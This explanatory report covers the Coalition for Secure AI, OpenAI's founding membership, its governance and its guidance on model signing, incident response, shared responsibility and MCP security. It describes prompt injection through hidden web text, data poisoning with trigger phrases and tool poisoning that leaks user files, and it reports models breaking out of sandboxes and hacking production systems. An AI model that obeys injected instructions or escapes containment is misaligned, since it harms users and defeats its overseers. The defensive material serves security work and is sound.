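# OpenAI's founding membership in the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)

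## What is the Coalition for Secure AI, and what did OpenAI join?

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group that publishes free guidance and tools for protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and attack. It launched with 14 founding members, including OpenAI, on 18 July 2024 at the Aspen Security Forum, an annual security policy conference in Colorado. Its focus is narrower than "AI safety" because it deals mainly with what an attacker can do to an AI system or get out of it, and much less with the harm that the system itself might do.

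The founders joined at two levels. In its launch announcement, OASIS Open (2024), the nonprofit consortium that hosts the coalition, named Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal as Premier Sponsors, the higher tier. Its September release, *OASIS Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes EY, Protect AI, Trend Micro* (2024), lists the other eight as founding General Sponsors: Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Chainguard, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz. Google had spent the previous year bringing the group together, according to two of its security executives, Adkins and Venables (2024), in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*.

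### Who pays and who decides

MeriTalk's *Tech Biggies Launch Secure by Design AI Coalition*, a press account of the launch, describes OASIS Open as a consortium in Woburn, Massachusetts, that works on open standards and open-source projects in fields such as security and cloud computing. OASIS Open's format for public work is the Open Project, whose results stay permanently free to the public. Anyone may read and download a project's files under the OASIS Open handbook, and anyone with an account on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, may report errors or request changes. People who want to contribute text or code first sign a licence agreement that sets out what others may do with their work.

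An Open Project can also turn a document into a formal standard. The project's board approves a specification, at least three users attest that they have applied it successfully, the public gets 60 days to comment, and OASIS members can then object. An approved standard can be submitted to international bodies such as ISO. This process is optional, and documents that don't go through it remain advisory.

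Sponsors pay for the project's administration, legal work and events. CoSAI's *Join Us* page lists Premier membership at $70,000 a year. General Sponsors pay by size, from $1,300 for universities and some public bodies to $31,500 for companies with 2,000 or more employees. As a General Sponsor, OpenAI could owe at most $31,500 a year, a small sum for any of the large founders. In return, a sponsor gets a seat on the Project Governing Board, where each organisation has one vote whatever it pays. It also gets its logo on the website, a chance to have executives quoted in press releases, and a vote in elections to the board of OASIS Open. According to OASIS Open's *Board of Directors* page, that board includes employees of four coalition sponsors: Anthropic, EY, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

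The one clear benefit of the higher fee is the right to name a member of the Technical Steering Committee, the specialists who supervise the coalition's technical work. The governance rules of CoSAI (2024) give this right to each Premier Sponsor, but also to every founding sponsor. OpenAI therefore has, on paper, the same votes as Google for less than half the price. A General Sponsor that joined later has no automatic claim to a committee seat.

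The Project Governing Board has one representative from each sponsor and one from the steering committee. It controls the budget and partnerships and decides which workstreams exist. A workstream is a standing group that writes the coalition's guidance on one subject. There are now four, covering the AI supply chain, preparing defenders, risk governance and the design of agents (AI systems that take actions through software tools). The steering committee works out a roadmap for each workstream with the board and then oversees the writing. When a workstream's contributors agree that a document is finished, the workstream's leads ask the committee and the board for a five-day review. The committee votes, and if a full majority approves, the board has three to five days to reach consensus on the release. People who don't work for a sponsor can write for a workstream or lead one, but the board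 has the final say on what the coalition publishes, and all but one of its members represent paying organisations.

Membership tier has mattered less than participation, judging by who leads CoSAI's technical steering committee and board. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee* (2024) announced J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic as co-chairs of the committee, and CoSAI lists David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco as co-chairs of the board. Anthropic and Cisco both joined at the General level.

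The rules also reserve at least two committee seats, and at most one per active workstream, for organisations that pay nothing. The board fills them by consensus. The committee must choose its delegate to the board from the holders of these seats, so that no company has two votes there. In March 2025 the board voted unanimously to offer a seat to OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws. Rob van der Veer, who founded OWASP's AI security project, told colleagues that OWASP would be the first non-sponsor on the committee (van der Veer (2025), in *CosAI welcomes OWASP!*). If so, the committee had only sponsors for the first five months after it formed in October 2024. In 2026 CoSAI welcomed OWASP to the committee together with the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance, two other groups that publish work on AI.

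### What the charter covers and what it leaves out

The founders drew the scope broadly. In its charter CoSAI takes on the secure building, integration, deployment and operation of AI systems, and gives examples of the risks it has in mind:

- **Model theft.** Someone copies the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A thief who has them can run the model without the developer's permission or its safeguards.
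- **Data poisoning.** Someone plants doctored examples in the training data, so that the model learns a behaviour its developer never intended, such as misbehaving whenever a certain phrase appears.
- **Prompt injection.** Someone slips malicious instructions into the text a model reads, for instance in a web page or an email, and the model follows them in place of the user's.
- **Attacks on private training data.** A membership inference attack works out whether a particular record, say one patient's file, was in the training set. Model inversion reconstructs features of the training data from the model's behaviour. Gradient inversion does something similar with gradients, the numerical corrections that a model receives during training. The charter also covers simply getting a model to repeat confidential passages it has memorised.

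"Scaled abuse prevention" is on the list as well, without a definition; it presumably means stopping people from misusing a service in bulk.

The founders excluded topics in "the domain of content safety" from the coalition's scope. These include misinformation, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), hateful or abusive content, bias, and the generation of malware and phishing text.

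Much of the safety work at a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable models, falls outside the coalition's scope. The coalition covers stopping an intruder from copying a model, but not training that model to refuse when a user asks for a phishing email, or making it more truthful or less biased. The charter also doesn't mention alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue what its developers intend, or testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

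The boundary between what CoSAI covers and what it excludes is less strict than the list of exclusions suggests. The workstream on defenders is supposed to plan for AI models' hacking abilities, so these are in scope as a threat to defend against, though not as something to remove through training. CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* page also lists "responsible scaling policies" among the risk workstream's proposed products. Such policies tie a developer's safeguards to its models' capabilities, which is frontier safety work.

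*NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident raises both the security question of how to build a sandbox that models can't escape and the alignment question of why these models broke out. The coalition's charter gives it no mandate to answer the alignment question.

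The charter initially required little of members. Its dated commitments were a survey paper by the end of 2024 and a media event by early 2025. It also keeps each company's internal security work separate from the coalition's unless the company chooses to contribute it, and gives Google's Secure AI Framework as the example. However, the subheading of Google's launch-day announcement said the new forum would "leverage" that framework.

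### Was the guidance really fragmented?

In the charter, the founders justified the new group by saying that developers faced "a patchwork of guidelines and standards which are often inconsistent and siloed". They gave no example of two guidelines that conflict, but they listed five organisations whose work the coalition would try not to duplicate: the Open Source Security Foundation, the AI Alliance, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum. Adkins and Venables also named ML Commons. OpenAI was already a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, which it set up in 2023 with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

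That list shows that many groups work in this field, but not that their advice conflicts. The Partnership on AI, for example, covers responsible AI in general, and people could use its papers alongside a security manual without confusion. It also seems odd to respond to an excess of groups by creating another. The founders' best defence is that a group that includes the largest developers might draw in the other groups. This has happened to some degree, since two of the five now have seats on the steering committee.

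Better, though mixed, evidence for the complaint came two years later. On 21 April 2026 seven organisations met in Arlington, Virginia, and formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). They included the coalition, OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance, the US standards agency NIST and the security training company SANS Institute. SANS's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) quotes Rob T. Lee, the company's head of research. Lee's students ask which AI security framework to follow and get different answers from sources they respect, and defenders had been complaining of conflicting guidance for two years, since about the time of the coalition's launch.

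In May the Center for Internet Security (CIS), also a founder, announced MOSAIC in much the same terms. CIS's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) says existing frameworks "often conflict" and proposes starting with common definitions of basic terms. On OWASP's *MOSAIC* page, the organisers describe teams that "combine incompatible approaches, or disengage entirely and rely on hope".

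All of these accounts come from organisations that write or teach the guidance, and none of them has measured the problem. The only figures in the SANS announcement are about training (27 percent of organisations report breaches linked to gaps in their staff's skills), and they don't show whether conflicting documents caused any breaches. Still, the admission that competing frameworks clash is fairly believable, because the people who write them have little to gain from making it. So the coalition's founders were probably right in 2024 that the guidance was a patchwork, and the coalition had not fixed this by 2026. It is unclear whether things would have been worse without the coalition, because the volume of guidance kept growing in the meantime.

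MOSAIC may achieve little. In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, a message to OWASP's board, van der Veer (2026) called it a lightweight coordination platform. At worst, van der Veer wrote, it would produce a map of existing initiatives and a few terms to agree on, and at best it would lead to a field with a unified message. Van der Veer also asked the board to hurry the project through, for fear that one of the other organisations would set up a rival repository first.

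### Membership since the launch

The coalition grew quickly and then levelled off. Twenty companies, including EY, Dell and Mozilla, joined in September 2024, taking it past 30 members. CoSAI (2025) counted 45 partner organisations in June 2025, when the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Snyk joined as Premier Sponsors. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles* (2025) gave the figure as "more than 45" a month later. OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) gave it as "more than 40" in February 2026. The change in wording could reflect a small loss or no change.

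OASIS Open named eleven Premier Sponsors, the top tier, in July 2025 and ten in February 2026. Palo Alto Networks and Protect AI were no longer on the list, and Meta had joined it. Intel, a Premier Sponsor at the launch, was already a General Sponsor by the first anniversary. Meta's arrival matters more than the small drop in number because it put another big model developer in the same group as Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI.

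Several CoSAI sponsors have since backed other AI security groups. On 27 July 2026 NVIDIA, a founding Premier Sponsor, announced a separate Open Secure AI Alliance to build open-source defences for AI agents, backed by nearly 40 companies. Its membership had passed 120 by 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The roster in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* includes IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Cohere, all founders of CoSAI. Zscaler, another Premier Sponsor, joined the CSAI Foundation, also an AI security body, in August, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Qualys, Rubrik, and Zscaler Join CSAI Foundation as Vanguard Members* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not in NVIDIA's alliance when it launched, and Muncaster could not establish why. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears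 on the longer roster.

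## How can a user tell that an AI model has not been tampered with?

Workstream 1 deals with the supply chain of AI systems, which includes everything that goes into a system and every channel it passes through before someone uses it. An ordinary program's supply chain is mostly code, libraries and the tools that assemble them. A model's also includes training data and often other models. For example, a developer collects text from the web, trains a base model on it and perhaps uploads the result to a model-sharing hub such as Hugging Face. Another company may download that model, train it further on its own data (fine-tuning) and upload the new version. An attacker can interfere at any of these points.

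CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), the workstream's first paper, mostly lists ways to tamper with a model. An attacker can post doctored text online for a developer's web crawler to collect. An insider can change the proportions in which the developer mixes its data sources. In one example, 80 percent of the data comes from high-confidence sources, 15 percent from trusted news and 5 percent from forums, and a person who quietly changed those numbers could skew the model without altering any documents. An insider can also overwrite a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, and force training to restart from it. Some model files are dangerous even to open, because pickle, a Python format for saving data, can run any code an attacker has put inside.

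Tampering is also harder to spot in a model than in a program. A reviewer can read a program's source code and may find the malicious line, or can rebuild the program from the source and compare the result with the distributed copy. A model's weights are numbers, and no single one corresponds to a rule that a person could read. Testing helps, but a tester who doesn't know the phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour will probably never type it. Retraining a large model to compare the results would be very expensive, and the new weights would rarely match the originals exactly. So users mostly depend on records of how the developer made the model and who has handled it since.

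In the same paper, CoSAI argues that earlier guides, including Google's Secure AI Framework and one from the research organisation MITRE, concentrate on attacks against finished models and neglect these records. The paper covers threats thoroughly but is less helpful for setting priorities, because its tables pair each threat with a remedy and a likely impact without estimating how probable the threat is or what the remedy costs. The board-approved version still has a placeholder, "[PROVIDE REFERENCE TO REPOSITORY OF ARTIFACTS]", where a link should be.

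### Provenance and the plan to extend SLSA

Software developers already have a framework for such records, called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). It centers on provenance, a record of who made something, from what and by which steps. For a program, the record lists the source code, the build system and the build instructions. At SLSA's lowest level, the record only has to exist. At higher levels, the build system signs it, and at the highest level, the system must also be secure enough that the people running a build can't forge the record.

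In the charter, the founders proposed extending this to models. CoSAI said such a record should show who trained the model, whether they did so in a secure and auditable way, and whether anyone has tampered with it since. Google was already working on the idea, according to Adkins and Venables. A full record would be most useful after something went wrong. For example, if a dataset turned out to be poisoned, an investigator could look up every model trained on it.

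The workstream has made uneven progress on these questions. In June 2025 it said only that it expected to "review and discuss" versions of SLSA for model development. Its next paper, *Signing ML Artifacts*, which CoSAI's board approved that September, outlines provenance records but gives detailed instructions only for signatures. Signatures are enough to detect tampering after signing, but they don't show whether the training was secure.

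The September paper treats a signature as a way to attach a name to a claim. A developer might claim that a model consists of exactly these files, came from a certain process and certain data, or reached a certain score on a test. The signature proves who made the claim and that nobody has edited it, but not that the claim is true. Users decide whose claims to accept, and can stop trusting a developer who turns out to have lied.

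### How signing works, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to release a model made up of four files: two for the weights, one for the settings and one for the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model processes.

1. The developer runs each file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of digits called its hash. A tiny change in the file gives a completely different hash. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.
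2. The developer lists the four files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that nobody else has, and publishes the model, the manifest and the signature.
4. A user downloads everything. With the developer's public key, which anyone may have, the user's software confirms that the signature fits the manifest and comes from the developer the user expected.
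5. The software hashes the four downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

If someone has altered one byte in the second weights file, the user gets a result like this (the hashes are invented and shortened):

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 7be1… | 7be1… | Yes |
| Tokenizer | 03fa… | 03fa… | Yes |
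| Weights, part 1 | c94d… | c94d… | Yes |
| Weights, part 2 | 51e8… | d206… | No |

A single mismatch makes the whole check fail. Finding a harmful file with the original hash by guessing would take an attacker around 2^256 attempts, more than any computer could make. If the attacker rewrites the manifest to match the altered file, the developer's signature no longer matches the manifest. The attacker's remaining option is to sign the new manifest with another key. That signature is valid, so a user who checks only that the model has a signature, and not whose it is, will accept the altered model.

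Signing one manifest is also more practical than signing every file separately. The user has only one signature to check, and files from different versions can't be mixed up unnoticed. A computer can hash many files at once, and someone who needs only some of the files can check just those. For extremely large models, CoSAI suggests hashing portions of each file.

The coalition recommends OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that OMS keeps the signature in a separate file, so it works with any type of model and leaves the model unchanged. Developers can use their own long-lived keys or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an identity, such as an email address, through a short-lived certificate. Anyone can still verify the signature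 after the certificate expires, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, and a key valid only briefly is less useful to a thief.

The recommendation isn't independent, because Mihai Maruseac of Google chairs OpenSSF's model signing project and also edited both of the workstream's papers. But the coalition does give reasons for rejecting the alternatives. It says some handle very large models poorly and one ties users to Amazon's cloud. OMS is also free to use, so Google gains little if others adopt it.

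### What passes the check anyway

A signature can reveal only tampering that happens between signing and checking. If an attacker poisons the training data and the developer unknowingly signs the resulting model, every hash will still match because users have an exact copy of the poisoned model.

Attackers got into the system that SolarWinds, a maker of network software, used to build its product, and added a backdoor. The company then signed the result and sent it out as an ordinary update. CoSAI cites SolarWinds as a case of leaked signing keys, but the attackers didn't need the key. AI developers face the same danger from their own staff. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine learning files, cites a 2024 BBC report that TikTok's owner had sacked an intern for sabotaging an AI project.

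The coalition's partial remedy is to sign a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, which gives an insider less time to alter it unnoticed. NVIDIA, the coalition's main success story, signs models just before publishing them, according to its paper *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The signature therefore lets customers detect changes made after publication, but not changes made between training and release.

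Attackers can also use files that the signature doesn't cover. Many models come with templates, small files that format a user's message before the model receives it, and people often edit these after the developer has signed the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through such files. Signing the entire package and checking it whenever the model runs would prevent the attack, but according to the paper, this is rare on open hubs.

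*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines another difficulty, which arises with compressed models. People often quantise a model, storing its weights less precisely so that it fits on a smaller computer. This changes nearly every byte, so the original signature no longer applies and legitimate compression looks like tampering. Whoever compresses the model has to sign the new version, and the user has to trust that person as well as the original developer.

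CoSAI has at times overstated the benefits of model signing. *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains* (2025), its summary for executives, says that automated verification "eliminates manual security reviews". In the full paper, CoSAI instead tells developers to combine signing with rigorous testing, because a signature does not guarantee that a model performs well or treats people fairly. The June paper lists preventing intellectual property theft as a benefit of signing. Signing can stop a stranger from passing off a model as the developer's, but it does not prevent theft, because a thief who copies the weights can delete the signature and run the model.

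### The stages of adoption

The September paper sets out three levels of maturity. At the lowest level, a developer signs the finished files. At the second, developers link their signatures. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a base model would attach a signature that refers to the base model's, so a user can trace the hospital's model back to the base model. At the highest level, the signed record also describes the training process and test results in a form that software can read. A bank's system could then automatically refuse any model that lacks a required safety test or was trained on an unapproved dataset.

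An organisation needs the cooperation of others to move beyond the lowest level. If the base model's developer never signed it, the hospital can't produce a complete chain, however careful it is. CoSAI acknowledges this and advises organisations to keep whatever partial checks they can. The paper describes each level in only a few sentences and gives no test for whether an organisation has reached it, so a company and its auditor could reasonably disagree about which level the company has reached.

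A planned document, the Artifact Integrity Maturity Model, may settle such disputes. CoSAI (2026) listed it as "coming soon" in its mid-2026 review of the coalition's second year, but there was no sign of its release by early December. The workstream seems to have slowed. The review lists five publications issued after the signing paper, on incident response, agents and the division of security duties between companies.

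### Who has adopted signing?

The best-documented example of model signing is NVIDIA, which has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025 and marks them with a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA illustrates the badge with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Users verify the copy with NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but users still have to trust that NVIDIA received them intact from Meta.

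IBM signs models in its Granite family, and IBM's *Signature verification* explains how users can check the signatures. Google was working on a prototype for Kaggle, its own model hub, according to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop OMS. OpenSSF has proposed that hubs automatically sign every upload under the uploader's account. That would spread signatures quickly, but an attacker using a stolen account could also get a signature. Users who relied on the hub's badge instead of checking signatures themselves would also have to trust the hub, which developer signing was meant to avoid.

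Checking models is less advanced than signing them. NVIDIA's software for running models compares downloaded files with expected checksums, which are hashes without a signature. It does this automatically, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* leaves the signature check to the user as a separate step. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found the same pattern more widely, with developers signing models in practice but checks at download still manual. Red Hat, a business software company, sells a product that can check a model before it starts, but only if an administrator has turned this on. Google (2025) hopes that the tools people use to build models will eventually sign and verify them without extra work.

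Some AI models are now signed, but signing is not yet routine, and the clearest adopters are companies that helped write the standard. Without figures on how many users verify signatures, it is hard to say how much tampering signing would catch. I guess it would catch little until signatures are checked by default.

### What can customers of a closed model check?

A user can run this check only with the model's files, which most customers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google don't have. They send text to the company's servers and get text back, so they have nothing to hash. People who download open-weight models, including OpenAI's, do have the files, but they can run the check only if the developer has signed them.

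A developer that doesn't release its model weights can still use signatures internally, for example to confirm that the model on its servers is the one its researchers trained. CoSAI warns against assuming that models are safe because they are kept in-house, since an employee with access to storage could alter one and leave few traces. Customers can't see whether a company makes these checks. The coalition advises them to ask for evidence: scans of the provider's software for known flaws, access logs, provenance records, outside audits and cryptographic proof that the servers run the declared configuration. A large bank might get some of this from its provider, but a small firm paying by credit card probably won't.

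Proof of what a server is running may become easier to obtain. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation took over TRACE, an open standard developed by AMD, Intel, Microsoft and two other organisations for verifiable evidence of what an AI system is doing while it runs (Kovacs, 2026, *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*). Such evidence could in principle let a customer confirm that a provider hadn't swapped one model for another. The provider would have to take part, and a model poisoned during training would still pass the check.

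## What does the coalition advise defenders, risk managers and builders of agents?

The coalition's other three workstreams mostly deal with AI systems that are in use, when attackers can send them text. Even a model that reaches a company exactly as its developer released it can leak customer data in response to a cleverly worded request.

### Defending AI systems, or defending against AI?

The founders first gave Workstream 2 a different task. In the charter, CoSAI asked it for a framework showing organisations what to invest in to counter the hacking abilities of AI models as those abilities grew. Even a hospital that used no AI could have followed it, because criminals could still attack the hospital with a capable model.

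The workstream's first report, CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems, V 1.0* (2025), is mostly about protecting AI systems. It lists three ways AI changes a company's risks: attackers can target the company's AI, they can use AI to attack anything else, and a compromised model can make bad decisions, for instance when it reviews expenses. The second was the charter's subject, and it gets one sentence in the list. The summary also forecasts, without citing a source, that AI-enabled threats would arrive within one to two years.

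The report is more useful on why AI systems need their own defences. Ordinary software is supposed to keep its instructions apart from the data it processes, but a language model receives both as text, which is why prompt injection works. Security teams can't stop such an attack by disconnecting one infected computer, and they may not see it unless they keep a record of the model's inputs and outputs. CoSAI cites Samsung, whose engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. The investigation found leaks across several sessions, which is why CoSAI wants companies to be able to search their prompt histories.

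CoSAI also reviewed the existing guides and found that they describe dangers better than remedies. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, for example, covers more than 80 attack techniques but lacks matching defences. The report ends by recommending investment in four areas: an inventory of AI systems, incident response, threat modelling and "zero trust", in which a system checks every request wherever it comes from. It gives no cost estimates, so it offers little help to a security chief who can't afford all four. The workstream has since published papers on incident response and zero trust.

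### What to do when someone hijacks a chatbot

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is the more practical of the workstream's two 2025 papers. Suppose a travel company's assistant reads hotel websites, and one hotel's page contains hidden text telling it to send the customer's booking details to an outside address. This is prompt injection through a web page. CoSAI's general workflow and its sample playbook for prompt injection together give roughly these steps:

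1. **Keep records beforehand.** The company logs every prompt and answer, the user's identity, the model version, the pages the assistant retrieved and the tools it used. It keeps the exact answers, because the model may respond differently if an investigator repeats the question.
2. **Look for the attack.** Software scans users' messages, retrieved pages and the assistant's own settings for known attack wording.
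3. **Copy the evidence.** Staff save the logs and the assistant's memory before they change anything. Clearing the memory may stop the attack, but it also destroys the traces.
4. **Close the route the attacker used.** If the instruction came from a user, staff suspend that user's session and a person reviews it. If it came from a web page, as here, they filter or remove the page. If someone altered the assistant's settings, they take the assistant offline.
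5. **Alert the security team** and send it the full trail of what happened.
6. **Repair, then attack again.** Staff fix the underlying weakness, try to reproduce the attack and restore the service in stages. They hold a review within one to two weeks.

The second step is the weakest because the playbook has the software look for known attack templates, and the procedure ends if it finds none. An attacker who words the instruction in a new way may get through, and the company would have to find the leak another way, such as by noticing an unusual tool call in the logs.

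The playbook also has a technical fault. CoSAI wrote it for CACAO, an OASIS format that lets security software run playbooks automatically. But CoSAI labels the playbook "incident-response" and some of its steps "decision", and neither label is in the lists of CACAO types printed a few pages earlier. A security team would probably have to correct the file before its software could run it.

Neither paper contains the framework that the charter promised. The incident response paper lists AI-written malware and phishing as types of incident, but none of its six sample playbooks covers them. Five deal with attacks on AI systems and the sixth with stolen cloud credentials. Neither paper links a company's spending to what models can do. CoSAI has since widened the workstream's stated aim to cover the use of AI by businesses, attackers and defenders, though the aim still mentions advances in models'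 offensive abilities.

CoSAI dealt more directly with models' hacking abilities in two publications from August and September 2026. The August post, on sandboxing, opens with an incident from the documentation for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, in which a researcher learned from an unexpected email that the model had broken out of its container. The zero trust paper, published in September, treats the AI system as a possible insider threat. Their advice is for organisations that run AI systems, so a hospital without any AI still has to look elsewhere for guidance.

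### Who is responsible for a leak?

Workstream 3 covers risk governance, which means deciding who looks after each risk and how to check that they do. Under the charter, it was to produce a taxonomy of risks and controls, a checklist and a scorecard, covering both security and privacy. The workstream's name no longer includes privacy, and CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) lists consumer privacy as outside the coalition's scope.

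CoSAI's Risk Map, kept in a public code repository, is the closest thing to the promised taxonomy. It is a framework for identifying, analysing and reducing security risks in AI systems, and it divides the people involved into eight roles, including data provider, model provider, application developer and user. An appendix to the Shared Responsibility Framework suggests that an organisation take a risk, such as model theft, and record who owns it, who puts the safeguard in place, who checks the safeguard and who may accept the remaining risk. At a bank with its own fraud-detection model, these might be the head of fraud, the cloud team, the auditors and the risk committee. If the bank can't name someone for one of the four responsibilities, it can fix that gap before anyone steals the model.

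The Shared Responsibility Framework applies the same thinking across companies. It divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Each component in a layer should have exactly one accountable party. The framework's title page credits Workstream 2, but CoSAI's mid-2026 review put the group responsible under Workstream 3.

CoSAI gives the example of a chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection. Suppose a furniture retailer built the chatbot on a model bought from a developer and runs it on a cloud service. A user tricks it into revealing other customers' addresses. The duties described below come from CoSAI, while the failures are illustrative.

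| Party | What it is accountable for | A failure that could have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How easily prompt injection works on the base model, and documenting known weaknesses | The provider knew of this weakness and left it out of the documentation |
| Cloud platform | Separating customers' processes, so that damage stays contained | The attacker could also reach another company's data |
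| Application developer (here, the retailer) | Guardrails, checks on input and limits on data access | The chatbot could read every customer's record when it needed only one |
| Deploying organisation (also the retailer) | Classifying data, deciding what the chatbot may see and planning for incidents | Nobody had marked addresses as confidential |

More than one of these failures can occur at once. If the provider concealed the weakness and the retailer gave the chatbot too much access, each has its own fault to fix, and neither can use the other's as an excuse. But the retailer holds two of the four sets of duties, including the access controls that CoSAI says should have kept the chatbot away from the data.

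This division is convenient for model providers. The framework makes them accountable for the model's weakness to prompt injection, but it sets no minimum for how resistant a model must be. A provider could document the weakness thoroughly, sell the model anyway and argue that it had done its part. Still, the retailer is the only party that knows what is in its database and what the chatbot needs to read, so it makes sense for the retailer to control access.

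A company's duties depend on what it buys. If the retailer builds on a managed platform, it is responsible for the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a chatbot how to behave, but the seller is responsible for the prompt if the retailer buys a finished chatbot. CoSAI lists ChatGPT as an example of a finished product. OpenAI would be responsible for the application, the platform and the model, while a company whose staff use ChatGPT would be responsible for training them and deciding what data they may enter.

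CoSAI tells customers to check that a provider has done its part by asking for, at a minimum, model cards (summaries of a model's abilities and limits), training data documentation, bias evaluations, results of simulated attacks and a list of software components. The framework sets no penalty for a provider that refuses or fails in its duties and leaves consequences to the law and to contracts, so the retailer would have to negotiate any contractual penalties before the leak.

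The framework also doesn't change what a company owes its own customers. In the post that introduced the framework, *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026), CoSAI recalls that Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but it lost and had to pay $812.02. The retailer's customers would likewise turn to the retailer first, and it would then have to recover what it could from its suppliers.

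CoSAI breaks its own main rule in places. Chuvala (2026), in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, sums up the rule as saying that "shared" is not a valid final answer. In the framework's summary table, 11 of the 20 entries for customers read "Shared". All 20 entries for providers read "Provider-managed", even where the customer supposedly has full accountability. For the most autonomous agents, CoSAI says outright that the agent platform's provider and the application developer share accountability. For a company that wants to settle who does what, the detailed lists of duties are a better guide than the summary table.

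### Securing agents

Prompt injection is more dangerous with an agent because the agent can act on a malicious instruction, for example by sending a file or placing an order. The coalition launched Workstream 4 in June 2025 to develop secure designs for agents. The following month, its Technical Steering Committee published three principles. In OASIS Open's summary, agents should be "Human-governed and Accountable", "Bounded and Resilient" and "Transparent and Verifiable". For an agent that orders office supplies, this could mean that a named manager is responsible for its purchases, that it can access only the ordering system and has a spending limit, and that it logs every order for someone to check.

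The principles are too general to settle many design questions, and CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) goes into more detail. MCP is a standard, originally from Anthropic, for connecting models to tools and data. CoSAI sorts "nearly forty" threats into 12 categories, though its numbered list stops at 34. The list has 19 conventional security problems, eight known problems that MCP changes or worsens, and seven new ones that come from MCP's design. CoSAI deserves credit for attributing these seven to the protocol itself, since Anthropic is a sponsor and helped with the paper.

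One of the seven is tool poisoning. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends a list of tools with descriptions, which the model uses to choose a tool. An attacker could offer a currency converter whose description includes an instruction to read the user's private files first and include their contents in the request. The user sees only a converted price. The protocol's specification therefore advises treating descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and asking a person to approve each use of a tool. CoSAI warns that people who see many such requests start approving them without reading them.

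CoSAI's *After RSAC 2026 the MCP Security Question Everyone Kept Asking* gives developers a firmer rule about access tokens, the digital passes that let software act for a user. A server should never forward a token it receives, but should exchange it for a new one at each boundary between systems. For example, if an agent asks a calendar server to book a room, the server should get a new token for the room-booking system, ideally one that works nowhere else. Anyone who stole that token could book rooms but couldn't read the user's email. CoSAI links this kind of failure to a flaw at the software company Asana in May 2025, which may have exposed data among as many as 1,000 organisations.

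### Did the papers arrive on time, and does anyone use them?

Under the charter, each of the three original workstreams had to produce a landscape paper, a survey of the problem and existing work, by the end of 2024. CoSAI announced the supply chain paper on 26 June 2025, and its board approved the defenders report on 14 July, both about six months late. Neither the coalition's first-anniversary announcement nor its review of the second year lists a landscape paper on risk governance, so that paper may never have been published.

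The delay was not very serious. The steering committee formed only in October 2024, which left it less than three months to oversee three papers. The missing paper also matters less now that the coalition has published the Risk Map and the Shared Responsibility Framework, which give risk managers more to work with than a survey would. More recent work has come out faster. In July 2026 CoSAI listed the zero trust paper, the Artifact Integrity Maturity Model for the supply chain and a second version of the MCP guidance as coming soon, and by 5 October it had introduced all three on its blog.

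Evidence that organisations follow the guidance is much harder to find. The clearest statement comes from VE3, a technology company that sponsors the coalition. Its managing director said in OASIS Open's release marking the coalition's first anniversary that CoSAI's work had "deeply influenced" the company's approach to AI security and shaped its internal practices. The release gives no details of what changed, and sponsors have a reason to praise a project they pay for.

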